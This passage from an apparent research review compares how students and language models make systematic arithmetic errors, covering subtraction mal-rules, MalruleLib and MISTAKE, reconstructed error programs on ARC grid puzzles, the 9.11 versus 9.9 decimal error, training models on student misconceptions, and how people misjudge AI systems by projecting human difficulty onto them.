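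Two-column problems can't reveal every bug, however many a child answers. Some children borrow correctly once, but when the next column needs borrowing too, they take the smaller digit from the larger. They answer 824 − 157 with 747 instead of 667, yet they get every two-column problem right. The researcher therefore has to decide which rules are plausible before choosing the problems.

*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that do teaching work, includes a subtraction test designed in this way. An invented learner answers eight problems by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The learner correctly answers the two problems that need no borrowing, which is evidence for the rule because a careless learner would be unlikely to make mistakes on exactly the problems that need borrowing. Three of the wrong answers are to problems without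 a zero, so the learner's trouble can't be only with zeros. To pass, the AI system has to state the exact rule rather than just diagnose "a borrowing problem".

Even a rule that fits all the answers may not be the one the child used. Earlier researchers had reproduced many common bugs by editing a model of correct subtraction, for example by making it borrow in every column. Brown and VanLehn argue that this success showed only how expressive the modelling language was, because the researchers had to pick the edits that worked.

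Sometimes no rule fits a student's answers. Orey and Burton report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have made slips or switched between repairs, as VanLehn found.

### A library of mal-rules

MalruleLib, the library built by Chen and colleagues, works in the opposite direction, from known mal-rules to the wrong answers they produce. It contains 101 mal-rules from 67 works of education research, covering topics from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra. Each mal-rule has one program for the correct method and another for the faulty one. The library also has 498 problem templates, about five per mal-rule, and filling them with different numbers yields more than a million problems, with written steps for both methods.

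One mal-rule, borrowing without reducing the next column, gives 45 instead of 35 for 561 − 526. Taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column also gives 45, because the units digits, 1 and 6, differ by 5. The library uses numbers that trigger the mal-rule, but the resulting answer can still fit another rule, as it does here.

This ambiguity affects the main test, in which a model is given one of a student's wrong answers and has to predict another. The answer 561 − 526 = 45 alone isn't enough to predict how the same student would work out 408 − 384. A student who borrows without reducing will answer 124, and one who takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 184. A model that predicts the wrong one of these may still have reasoned well. Showing the student's working removes the ambiguity, since only a student who borrowed will have written 11 − 6. With the working included,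 models' average accuracy on differently worded problems rose from 40.5% to 46.5%.

Ambiguity can't be the main reason for the low scores, though. Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the test that described the misconception in words, so the models didn't have to infer it, and average accuracy was only 32.3%. They suggest that models find it hard to turn a description into exact steps, and that training teaches models to correct mistakes instead of copying them.

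The wording of the new problem mattered more than the working. Without working, average accuracy was 56.1% when the new problem used the same template as the example. On such problems, gpt-oss-120b predicted 77.1% of the students' wrong answers, although it solved only 65.0% of the library's problems correctly, so copying a pattern of errors can evidently be easier than doing the mathematics.

### Pairing wrong answers with misconceptions

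In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) present MISTAKE, a method that doesn't need a list of known mal-rules. A language model generates three wrong answers to a question, proposes a misconception that could explain each one, and then answers the question as a student with that misconception would. If this produces the same wrong answer, the pair of misconception and answer gets more weight when the researchers train the model on its own examples.

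In one question, students must find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 17 − (−10) = 27. For the wrong answer 17, the model guesses that the student thinks the range is the largest number. A simulated student with that belief also answers 17, so this pair of wrong answer and guessed misconception passes. For the wrong answer 2, the model guesses that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. This guess is too vague, and the pair fails because the simulated student answers 12.

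The check tests only whether a misconception could lead to the answer, so it doesn't solve the identification problem. For 52 − 37 = 25, both "takes the smaller digit from the larger" and "borrows without reducing the next column" would pass. Some vague guesses at the misconception also pass, because the simulated student chooses from four options. A student who picked at random among the three wrong ones would choose the original answer a third of the time.

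Ross and Andreas tested the method on 1,857 school questions from Eedi, a mathematics learning platform. Expert teachers had written the wrong options and matched many of them to misconceptions. Training improved a small Llama model slightly on two tasks. Given a misconception, the model chose the matching wrong option 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. When it had to infer the misconception from a wrong answer, its score rose from 0.178 to 0.204, where ranking the correct misconception first scores 1, ranking it second scores 1/2, and so on.

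The method was more useful for writing distractors. When the researchers kept only the model's wrong answers that passed the check, the share matching one of the experts' distractors rose from 22.6% to 37.1%. The same check raised GPT-4.1's share from 44.7% to 49.0% without any training.

MISTAKE and MalruleLib both concern models imitating errors, which even strong models found harder than answering correctly. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the Eedi questions but chose the wrong option matching a stated misconception only 66.3% of the time.

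### Grid puzzles

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed rules behind spontaneous errors by both people and models. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

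The human answers came from an earlier study in which more than 1,700 people attempted 800 puzzles, with up to three tries at each. LeGris and colleagues removed blank answers, copies of grids shown in the puzzle, and probable slips, such as larger grids with only one or two wrong cells. This left 7,402 wrong answers to 723 puzzles.

They tested the reasoning models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running GPT-OSS-120B at high, medium and low reasoning effort. Each of the four configurations attempted 400 of the puzzles ten times each.

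Every puzzle in the analysis had a correct program, written in a small language of 160 operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. A Gemini model received this program and one wrong answer, then suggested 15 edited versions, each with at most two, four or eight changed lines. The researchers ran every version and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer. For grids of ten or more cells, they allowed up to two mismatches.

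This method reproduced 49.1% of the human errors and, depending on the configuration, 51.5% to 62.8% of the configuration's errors. Most of the successful programs differed from the correct one by only a few lines. For comparison, the researchers tried every possible one-line change to the 400 correct programs written by hand. These 16 million edits reproduced 25.8% of the human errors on those puzzles, about half as many as Gemini's suggestions did.

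LeGris and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining errors need more edits and that others may follow no coherent rule. Their method also can't add lines to a program, so it probably misses errors in which the solver used a more complicated rule than the correct one.

### Several programs for one grid

The identification problem applies to grids as much as to subtraction. Half of the human errors that the method reproduced matched at least two different programs, and some matched as many as twelve. Suppose a puzzle requires turning single cells into 3 × 3 squares of a new colour, and someone leaves the centre cell in its old colour. The same grid would result whether they recoloured only the background cells or drew the ring around the centre and skipped the step that fills it in.

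LeGris and colleagues measured the problem by generating 148 wrong answers with programs they had chosen. When the method could change up to three lines, it found a matching program for all but one of the answers, but it found the exact program that produced the answer only about two-thirds of the time.

A second grid could separate the candidates, as 50 − 28 does for subtraction. Only 14 of the 400 puzzles with handwritten programs have a second grid, and the people in the study saw only the first. Each puzzle also has its own rule. The experiment therefore can't show whether anyone would repeat a faulty rule, and none of the reconstructed rules would count as a bug by Brown and VanLehn's standard. But a grid contains much more information than a two-digit number, so a program is less likely to match it by luck.

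Besides luck, another concern is that Gemini saw the wrong answer before suggesting edits, so Brown and VanLehn's objection to hand-picked edits applies here too. A useful control would give the method arbitrary wrong grids that no person or model had produced. If it also reproduced half of those, its success with real errors would be little evidence that it had found the rules behind them.

### Simpler rules and partial fits

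The programs that reproduced human errors were shorter than the correct ones. The method deletes any line that no longer affects the output, which could have caused the difference, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers. It shortened the handwritten programs by an average of 5.2% for correct answers and 19.1% for human errors. In one puzzle, the correct rule tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and selects the one that fits its surroundings. Two common wrong answers match a program that always applies the same rotation or reflection, which makes 14 lines of the correct program unnecessary.

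Other programs fit only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the least common shape should turn red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Of the human errors that the method reproduced, 20.9% matched programs that got only some of the examples right. Another 1.7% matched programs that got all of them right and differed from the correct rule only on the new grid. Those answers are arguably not errors, because nothing in the puzzle ruled them out.

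Programs that fit only some of the examples worked for the first example or examples more than twice as often as for the last. LeGris and colleagues think people may settle on a rule that seems good enough and stop checking. But puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first, and a rule that misses a complication would tend to fit those.

The remaining 77.4% came from programs that got none of the examples right. Some of these programs are near misses, since a person who leaves out one step may get every example slightly wrong. In other cases, the person would have had to overlook that the rule failed on every example, which makes it more likely that they were using a different rule.

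The researchers also had a language model sort the programs into categories. Choosing the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape, was the most common error for people (45.2%) and for every model configuration. People's other errors included leaving out part of the rule (11.9%) and applying the wrong kind of transformation to the right objects (10.8%). Another 22.3% of their errors fitted no category.

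These categories are less reliable than the programs. In the test with 148 known errors, the method assigned the correct category to at most 76.4% of them. Gemini models both suggested and sorted the programs, so some of the resemblance between people and models may come from Gemini's tendencies.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Reasoning effort changed both how many errors GPT-OSS made and what they looked like. The following results are for the 400 puzzles that the models attempted:

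| | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS, high | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.9% | 80.6% | 72.3% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Errors reproduced | 52.4% | 51.5% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| Extra shortening, in percentage points | 13.9 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| Program fits some examples | 22.1% | 33.6% | 33.0% | 19.6% | 14.7% |
| Program fits no error category | 22.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 22.8% | 33.4% |

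"Extra shortening" is the reduction beyond what the method produced for correct answers. The last two rows cover only errors that the method reproduced.

At lower reasoning effort, GPT-OSS's errors matched simpler programs, which fitted the examples less often and were harder to classify. A difference in training can't explain the change, because the weights stayed the same. The model also missed easier puzzles at low effort, which could have affected the averages, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 56 puzzles that people and every configuration sometimes missed. The extra shortening still rose as effort fell, from 18.6 points at high effort to 23.3 at medium and 29.3 at low.

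LeGris and colleagues conclude that both people and models simplify when their resources are limited. The evidence for models is good because the researchers varied GPT-OSS's effort directly. They didn't vary people's time or effort, so the human errors are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

More effort changes the kind of errors as well as their number. At high effort, GPT-OSS's wrong answers more often came from a rule that explained part of the evidence. Such a rule may look convincing to someone who checks only one or two examples.

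### Similar errors on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues trained three classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into groups, to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers' only input was how often each operation appeared in a reconstructed program compared with the correct one. They scored between 0.65 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, a classifier with a score of 0.65 would pick out the model's error 65% of the time.

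For GPT-OSS at medium and low effort, which was less accurate than people, the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.77. For GPT-OSS at high effort and Qwen, which were both more accurate than people, the scores were between 0.57 and 0.63 and not reliably better than chance. The stronger models also gave the classifiers fewer errors to learn from, with 197 from Qwen and 236 from GPT-OSS at high effort, compared with 714 at medium and 991 at low. This may explain their lower scores, so the scores don't establish that stronger models make more human-like errors.

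The classifiers found some differences. Programs for model errors more often added an arithmetic step, such as doubling a number (10–16%, compared with about 5% for people). Programs for human errors more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step (about 12%, compared with 2–9% for models). A classifier that used more than counts of operations might separate the two groups better. The method also reproduced only about half of the errors, so model and human errors could differ more in the other half.

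But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, people's success rates had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with those of each model configuration. Correlations between configurations were much higher, at 0.49 to 0.82.

As with the multiple-choice questions, both results can be true, because the classifiers compared only errors on puzzles that people and models had both missed. Two children might both sometimes subtract the smaller digit from the larger, one on problems with zeros and the other on long problems. On any problem they both get wrong this way, their answers will be identical and no classifier could tell them apart, even though they may have few missed problems in common.

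The 56 shared puzzles may also have unusually tempting wrong rules, which would make the errors look alike. On this evidence, human errors are more useful for working out how a model went wrong on a puzzle than for predicting which puzzles it will miss.

### Applying the method to mathematics

LeGris and colleagues suggest using their method to study mathematical errors but haven't done so. MalruleLib already has correct programs for hundreds of problem templates, so these would be easy to supply. Some well-known errors would also need only a small edit to the correct program. In the problem about fertilising a field, the correct program multiplies 8 hours by 3². Replacing 3² with 3 gives the usual wrong answer of 24.

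A single number, however, matches far more programs than a grid does. An answer of 24 may come from treating the work as proportional to the side, or from misreading the task as work along the edge of the field, for which 24 is correct. The problem about rolling dice could help separate these explanations, because the usual mistake there can come from overusing proportionality but not from confusing area with perimeter.

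Researchers would therefore need to look for one program that reproduces a model's answers to many problems, as Brown and VanLehn did with children's tests. This would also show whether a faulty rule is stable, which the grid puzzles couldn't. It would work best for errors in choosing or carrying out a method. If a model misreads a problem and then calculates correctly, the mistake happens before the program starts, so the program would also have to cover how the model reads the text.

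## Whether the same wrong answer has the same cause

Students and language models have both ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Education researchers have studied for decades how students compare decimals, and they can usually identify a student's misconception with a short test. Researchers have several explanations for the same error in models, but most are untested. To choose between them, researchers need to test pairs of numbers other than 9.11 and 9.9, and sometimes need to change the model itself.

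### How students compare decimals

Students who compare the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, a habit Smith and colleagues described, choose 9.11 because 11 is more than 9. Putt (1994) lists this habit as the first of three rules that Sackur-Grisvard and Leonard described in 1985. Resnick and colleagues named it the whole number rule in 1989.

The second rule is that the number with more digits after the point is smaller, the opposite of the first rule. Baturo and Cooper (1995) describe students who think 4.2 is larger than 4.865. Resnick and colleagues called this the fraction rule and argued that it probably comes from overextending the true principle that a larger denominator makes a fraction smaller. The third rule is an exception some students make to the whole number rule. They treat a number with a zero straight after the point as small, so they correctly put 4.09 below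 4.8.

A student who follows the fraction rule correctly chooses 9.9 over 9.11, so the famous question can't detect this misconception. Stacey (2005), in *Travelling the Road to Expertise*, describes a British survey in which 34% of 15-year-olds picked 0.625 as the smallest of five decimals, although it was the largest. The survey team hadn't known that students made this mistake. Stacey also gives pairs that separate the different ways of thinking:

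| Pair, larger number first | Whole number rule | Whole number rule with zero exception | Thousandths always smaller than hundredths | Decimals ordered like 1/3 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 and 4.63 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

These pairs come from a 30-item test. *A Longitudinal Study of Students' Understanding of Decimal Notation* (Steinle and Stacey) reports how more than 3,000 Melbourne students in grades 4 to 10 did on it. The test has five pairs like 4.8 and 4.63 and five like 5.736 and 5.62. On 72% of the 3,531 papers analysed, students got either all ten right or all five of one kind wrong and the other five right. Slips would not produce such a regular pattern. About one in six of the students who used the whole number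 rule, or who thought 0.3 was larger than 0.4, answered the same way more than two years later.

The two mistakes also follow different patterns across school years. According to the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions*, the share of students who generally chose the longer decimal fell from 74% in Year 4 to 5% in Year 10. The share who chose the shorter one stayed between 8% and 19%.

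In interviews, some students who thought 0.3 was larger than 0.4 had 1/3 and 1/4 in mind, while others had −3 and −4 in mind. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* describes a similar split among students who use the whole number rule. Some compare only the number of digits after the point, so they think 0.021 is larger than 0.21. Others read the digits after the point as 21 in both 0.21 and 0.0021, so they think the two are equal.

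### Tokens, strings and dates

Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Ni's review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the decimal error to this splitting. In Ni's account, 9.11 often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens and finds that 11 is larger. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) also attributes such errors largely to tokenization. Neither paper tests this explanation on the decimal error.

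If this explanation is right, Gemma and Qwen should make the mistake less often than Llama 3. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Llama 3 uses one token for a two-digit number such as 10, while Gemma and Qwen use one token for each digit. Gemma and Qwen therefore have no single token for 11 to compare with 9. The models also differ in training, so a better test would take a single model and group the digits into tokens differently. *Say Anything but This* (2026) cites experiments of this kind in which regrouping changed both accuracy and the types of error.

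The way numbers are split into tokens affects how models handle them, but smaller tokens aren't always better. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5, which groups digits in threes, was most accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Yet the models that used one token per digit made more errors overall in lining up the digits of two numbers.

Another explanation is that models treat numbers partly as strings, meaning sequences of characters. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate how similar two numbers were. They used every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 and compared the ratings with two measures:

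- **Numerical distance**, on a scale where the same gap counts for less between larger numbers.
- **Edit distance**, the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. For 100 and 200 it is 1.

On average, numerical distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone for 21%, and both together for 73%. Edit distance alone accounted for 16% when the prompt labelled the numbers as integers and 31% when it labelled them as strings. Each number was a single token in all six models, so splitting numbers into several tokens can't explain the results.

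The same tendency led to wrong choices. In one problem, the model needed a concentration close to 785 parts per million and had to choose 685 or 791. Although 791 is much closer, 685 differs from 785 by only one digit. On three-digit problems like this, the smallest Llama model made the wrong choice 36.9% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time.

Marjieh and colleagues did not test decimals, though, and edit distance measures how alike two numbers look, not which is larger. Software that sorts strings compares them one character at a time, so it would correctly put 9.9 after 9.11, because 9 comes after 1. The string explanation predicts the decimal error only with a further assumption, for example that longer strings mean larger numbers, as they do for whole numbers.

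The third explanation is that the model confuses decimals with dates or version numbers. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and 11 September comes after 9 September. Pairs such as 4.8 and 4.63 could help rule out dates, since no month has 63 days, but not version numbers. Version 4.63 comes after version 4.8, so this explanation predicts the same error as the whole number rule. Adding units might help distinguish the two. If the error disappears when the question asks about 9.11 metres and 9.9 metres, the model was probably treating the numbers as something other than decimals. If the error remains, a faulty rule for decimals is more likely.

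### Changing the answer from inside a model

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, looked for the cause by altering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it compared 9.8 with 9.11. The model answered incorrectly when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout and correctly when the layout was plainer. At one of the model's 32 layers, Sandoval copied the attention pattern, which determines how information moves between parts of the text, from the plainer layout into the question-and-answer layout. This corrected the answer at layer 10 but not at layers 9 or 11. Copying the pattern the other way produced the error in the plainer layout.

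The numbers were identical in both layouts, so the way they divide into tokens isn't enough to cause the error. Comparing a one-digit token with a two-digit token isn't enough either, because the model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in the layout that made it fail on 9.8 and 9.11.

Sandoval tested five pairs, and a student who follows the whole number rule would get all of them wrong:

| Pair | Whole number rule | Llama, question-and-answer layout |
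|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Wrong | Right |
| 7.9 and 7.85 | Wrong | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Wrong | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong |

In this small sample, the model gave a typical student's answer to the famous question without following the student's rule. Both errors involve a number ending in .11, which the model might have confused with a date or version number, but two errors are too few to tell.

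The repair worked on only one of the two pairs that the model got wrong, although Sandoval describes it as succeeding on 80% of the pairs tested. Sandoval also ran the main comparison 1,000 times, but with the model's randomness turned off, so the repetitions add little evidence. The experiment is good evidence that, for one pair of numbers, the layout affects the answer through attention in layer 10. It doesn't show why this layout leads to the error, so it doesn't favor any of the string, date and version explanations over the others.

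Students' errors can also depend on layout, so this dependence doesn't by itself distinguish models from students. Steinle and Stacey note that students in interviews frequently read decimals backwards, treating 0.123 as something like 321 thousandths, but rarely did so on the written test. Steinle and Stacey think the test's format discouraged the mistake.

A model may also give a wrong answer despite having the right information. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked several small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the larger number from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the classifier's objective to the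 models' training, which strengthened the internal ranking, improved their answers by only about 3%. If the same is true of 9.11 and 9.9, the model has the information it needs to compare them but fails to use it.

Researchers could test the date explanation by suppressing the parts of a model that respond to dates. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published descriptions of every neuron, or small processing unit, in the Llama model that Sandoval used, which makes those parts easier to find. If suppressing them corrected the answer, and suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons didn't, that would be good evidence for confusion with dates.

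Of the causes considered here, only prompt layout has direct experimental support as a cause of the decimal error, and only in one small model. Tokens and strings affect other number tasks, but their role in this error is still a proposal.

### Whether current models still make the error

Ni cites comparing 9.11 and 9.9 as a typical failure of leading models but gives no error rate for it. Ni also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on a wider range of number tasks. All three were more accurate at tasks such as comparing, converting and rounding numbers than at arithmetic and picking out digits. Claude Opus 4.6 remained accurate at comparing decimals up to a much greater length than the other two did. Ni sees this as support for the token explanation, but the three models differ in many other ways.

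Ni also tested Gemini 3 with little and with extensive reasoning, on problems with longer numbers than the standard ones. Extensive reasoning raised accuracy by 28.7 percentage points on the arithmetic group and by 9.3 points on the comparison group. Ni's explanation is that reasoning provides working memory for a calculation but can't change how the model represents the numbers it receives. The comparison group also started with higher scores, so it had less room to improve.

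These results make it likely that the leading models of 2026 usually compare short decimals correctly, but they don't show that the error is gone. Since a model could have learned the answer to the famous pair, a test should use every kind of pair in Stacey's table, with new numbers and several layouts.

### Teaching a model a misconception

Researchers can also start from a known cause by training a model to have a misconception and observing its errors. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues did this with small Llama, Phi and Qwen models. They generated linear equations of 16 types, with solutions that were either correct or contained one of 20 misconceptions from research on students. In one misconception, the student multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so 5x = 2(x + 3) becomes 5x = 2x + 3, which gives x = 1 instead of x = 2.

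Liu and colleagues first trained each model on 2,000 correct solutions per equation type, until it solved at least 90% of the equations. They then trained copies of it, each on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception. The copies learned most of the misconceptions, but they also started failing on equations where the misconception didn't apply. A student who multiplies out brackets incorrectly should still be able to solve an equation without brackets, but these models often couldn't.

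Sonkar, Chen and colleagues had already found this in Llama in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024). One misconception they studied treats multiplying a bracket as adding to it, so 2(x + 3) becomes 2 + (x + 3). On equations where this mistake was impossible, the model's accuracy was 64.1% after 100 examples of the misconception and 19.8% after 3,200.

Mixing in correct solutions largely solved the problem. For this misconception, Sonkar and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 23.2% to 87.4% when they added one correct solution for every four incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed with all three models that a small share of correct examples could be enough. The models still made the intended mistake where it applied.

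Llama learned some misconceptions much more easily than others. Some of Sleeman's pupils left out the division when solving 4x = 6 and wrote x = 6. Llama reproduced this mistake 94.5% of the time after 100 examples, but it wrongly expanded 2(3 × 4) as 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 only 9.4% of the time after 3,200 examples.

Liu and colleagues also taught models ten misconceptions at once, using 100 to 800 examples of each. These models learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. The same type of equation also appeared with several errors, which may have helped because the model had to learn which answer each prompt called for. With only 80 examples of each misconception, the models learned just one of the ten to the 90% standard.

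All of these models needed training examples that showed the working. When the examples contained only the wrong final answers, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples they received.

These experiments show that a model can learn a student's mal-rule and apply it consistently. They don't show that spontaneous errors arise in the same way, since the researchers deliberately taught the model every error. Errors taught without correct solutions also spread to unrelated equations, while Llama's decimal error affected only two of five similar pairs and, for one of them, depended on the layout. However, correct solutions kept the taught errors from spreading, and ordinary training text contains many correct solutions as well as incorrect ones, so a model could still have learned a narrow error from text.

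### Whether models learn errors from people

The common-source hypothesis is that models make the same errors as students because they learned those errors from text people wrote. This is plausible because the web contains a lot of incorrect mathematics, including the wrong "expert solutions" that Rabin and Quarfoot found for their problem about 7/17. Those solutions showed the steps leading to the answer, and Liu and colleagues' models needed such steps to learn a misconception.

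The hypothesis has two versions. In one, models copy mistakes that appear in the text. In the other, students and models learn from the same correct material and both generalise from it wrongly. Stacey cites the argument that lessons using only decimals of equal length encourage students to treat decimals as whole numbers. Training text full of version numbers could have the same effect on a model, even if the text contained no mistakes. A model could also learn to overuse proportionality from textbooks in which every answer is right. Removing incorrect solutions from the training text would prevent the error only if the first version is true.

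Models can also make systematic errors when their training data contains no mistakes to copy. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on artificial word problems with only correct solutions. It solved 99% of new problems of the same kind, but some of its remaining errors were systematic. The researchers could sometimes predict these errors from the model's internal activity before it began to write an answer. GPT-4 made similar errors on these problems. Ye and colleagues didn't compare the errors with students' misconceptions.

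The fraction rule offers a simple first test. In the Melbourne data, choosing the shorter decimal was as common as choosing the longer one by Year 7 and slightly more common by Year 10. If models copy students' mistakes, some models should occasionally answer that 5.62 is larger than 5.736. If their errors only favour the longer decimal, version numbers or a rule carried over from whole numbers would be a better explanation. This test wouldn't be conclusive, because the mistakes students make in class may not be the ones people write down online.

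A conclusive test would change the training text. Researchers could train three models from scratch, removing incorrect decimal comparisons from the text for the first, version numbers and dates for the second, and the same amount of unrelated text for the third. If the error became rarer only in the first model, that would confirm that models copy it. If the error were as common in the first model as in the third, copying would not explain it. A drop only in the second model would support the idea that correct text misleads models. The test has to show that the error depends on mistakes already in ordinary text, which adding mistakes would not do, because Liu and colleagues have already shown that models can learn errors this way.

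Training many models from scratch is expensive, but researchers could test more cheaply for traces of earlier learning. A model whose training text already contained a mistake should need fewer examples to learn it. Llama quickly learned the missing division, which would fit this, but leaving out a step may also be easier to learn than adding one. Researchers could therefore teach a model pairs of equally simple mal-rules, one common among students and one that students never use. If the model consistently learned the common ones faster, that would be evidence that its training text had included them.

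## What people infer from an AI system's mistakes

When people see an AI system make a mistake, they infer what else it will get wrong. Those inferences affect which problems they give it and how closely they check its answers. If they judge the system as they would a student, their inferences will be wrong wherever the two differ. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. It means assuming that what is hard for humans is also hard for an AI system, or that what seems similar to humans also seems similar to it.

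### The ability model

Projection starts from a way of judging people that usually works, which Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model. In this model, each person has one level of ability in a subject and each task has one level of difficulty. More able people do at least as well on every task, and nobody does better on a harder task than on an easier one. TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, uses a model of this kind to estimate students' proficiency.

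The ability model also describes how much a single result reveals. Suppose able students pass an easy task 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while weak students pass them 60% and 10% of the time. A teacher who knows nothing about a student thinks that the student is equally likely to be able or weak, then sees one result:

| Result | Chance if able | Chance if weak | Probability that the student is able |
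|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 5% | 40% | 11% |
| Fails the hard task | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Passes the easy task | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Passes the hard task | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Because the starting odds are equal, the last column is the chance for an able student divided by the sum of the two chances. For the first row this is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. Failing the easy task is stronger evidence of low ability because able students hardly ever do it. (Dreyfuss and Raux print their formal condition for failures with the inequality reversed, but the predictions they test need the direction shown here.)

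The teacher's estimate carries over to other tasks. The teacher should expect the student to pass another hard task about 16% of the time after the easy failure and 25% of the time after the hard failure.

Someone who projects makes the same calculation about an AI system, using human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for partial projection:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

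With λ = 0 there is no projection, and with λ = 1 the person treats the two kinds of difficulty as the same.

The calculation is misleading when the system's success doesn't depend on how hard people find a task. Suppose a good system passes 80% of tasks and a poor one 40%, regardless of difficulty. After any failure, the chance that the system is good is 25% (0.2/(0.2 + 0.6)). A person who used the teacher's numbers would instead say 11% or 31%, depending on whether the failed task was easy or hard. After a failure on an easy task, they would also expect the system to fail most hard tasks, although even the poor system passes 40% of them.

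### Predictions about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed problems whose difficulty for people did not predict whether an AI system would solve them. They used 414 multiple-choice TIMSS problems, from fourth grade to the end of high school, and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered each problem once in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. It therefore did worse than people on the easiest problems and far better on the hardest.

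They then paid people to make accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved a problem, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Each participant solved ten problems and gave a percentage chance for each. For every 10-point rise in a problem's difficulty for humans, predictions fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed.

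The predictions for ChatGPT averaged 80%, almost exactly its true score, but people overestimated it on the easiest problems, predicting about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, predicting 65%. The method may have exaggerated this pattern, because someone who has just struggled with a problem will have its difficulty in mind.

The gentler slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean participants projected less. The 10% of participants most optimistic about other people gave predictions with nearly the same slope, 3.5 points. Participants may have thought of ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

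Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one answer, right or wrong, to an easy or a hard problem and asked them to revise a prediction about a different, hard problem. Beliefs about ChatGPT changed as the ability model predicts, but more clearly after successes. They estimate that a success on a hard problem raised the prediction about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. They suggest that people also compare problems directly, so a failure on one hard problem lowers their predictions for other hard problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hard successes especially raise people's expectations of a system than that easy mistakes especially lower them.

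### Deciding which problems to hand over

Projection can also lead people to give an AI system the wrong tasks. Suppose a firm tries a system on hard problems and finds that it does better than the staff. Under the ability model, this means the system is more able than the staff, so the firm expects it to do better on easy problems too and gives it both kinds of task. If the system had done worse than the staff, the firm would have stopped using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects fully will never settle on using AI for just one of the two kinds of task, even when that would be best.

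In their experiment, people got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best choice was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Participants made 60 practice decisions, choosing a person or the AI each time and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then made one final decision about ten problems of each kind.

For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For another 58, it was a "black box" that the researchers described without reference to humans. Participants over-adopted if they gave the AI both kinds of problem, which 34% did with Morgan and 15% did with the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box, so the lower rate of over-adoption was almost fully matched by a higher rate of best choices.

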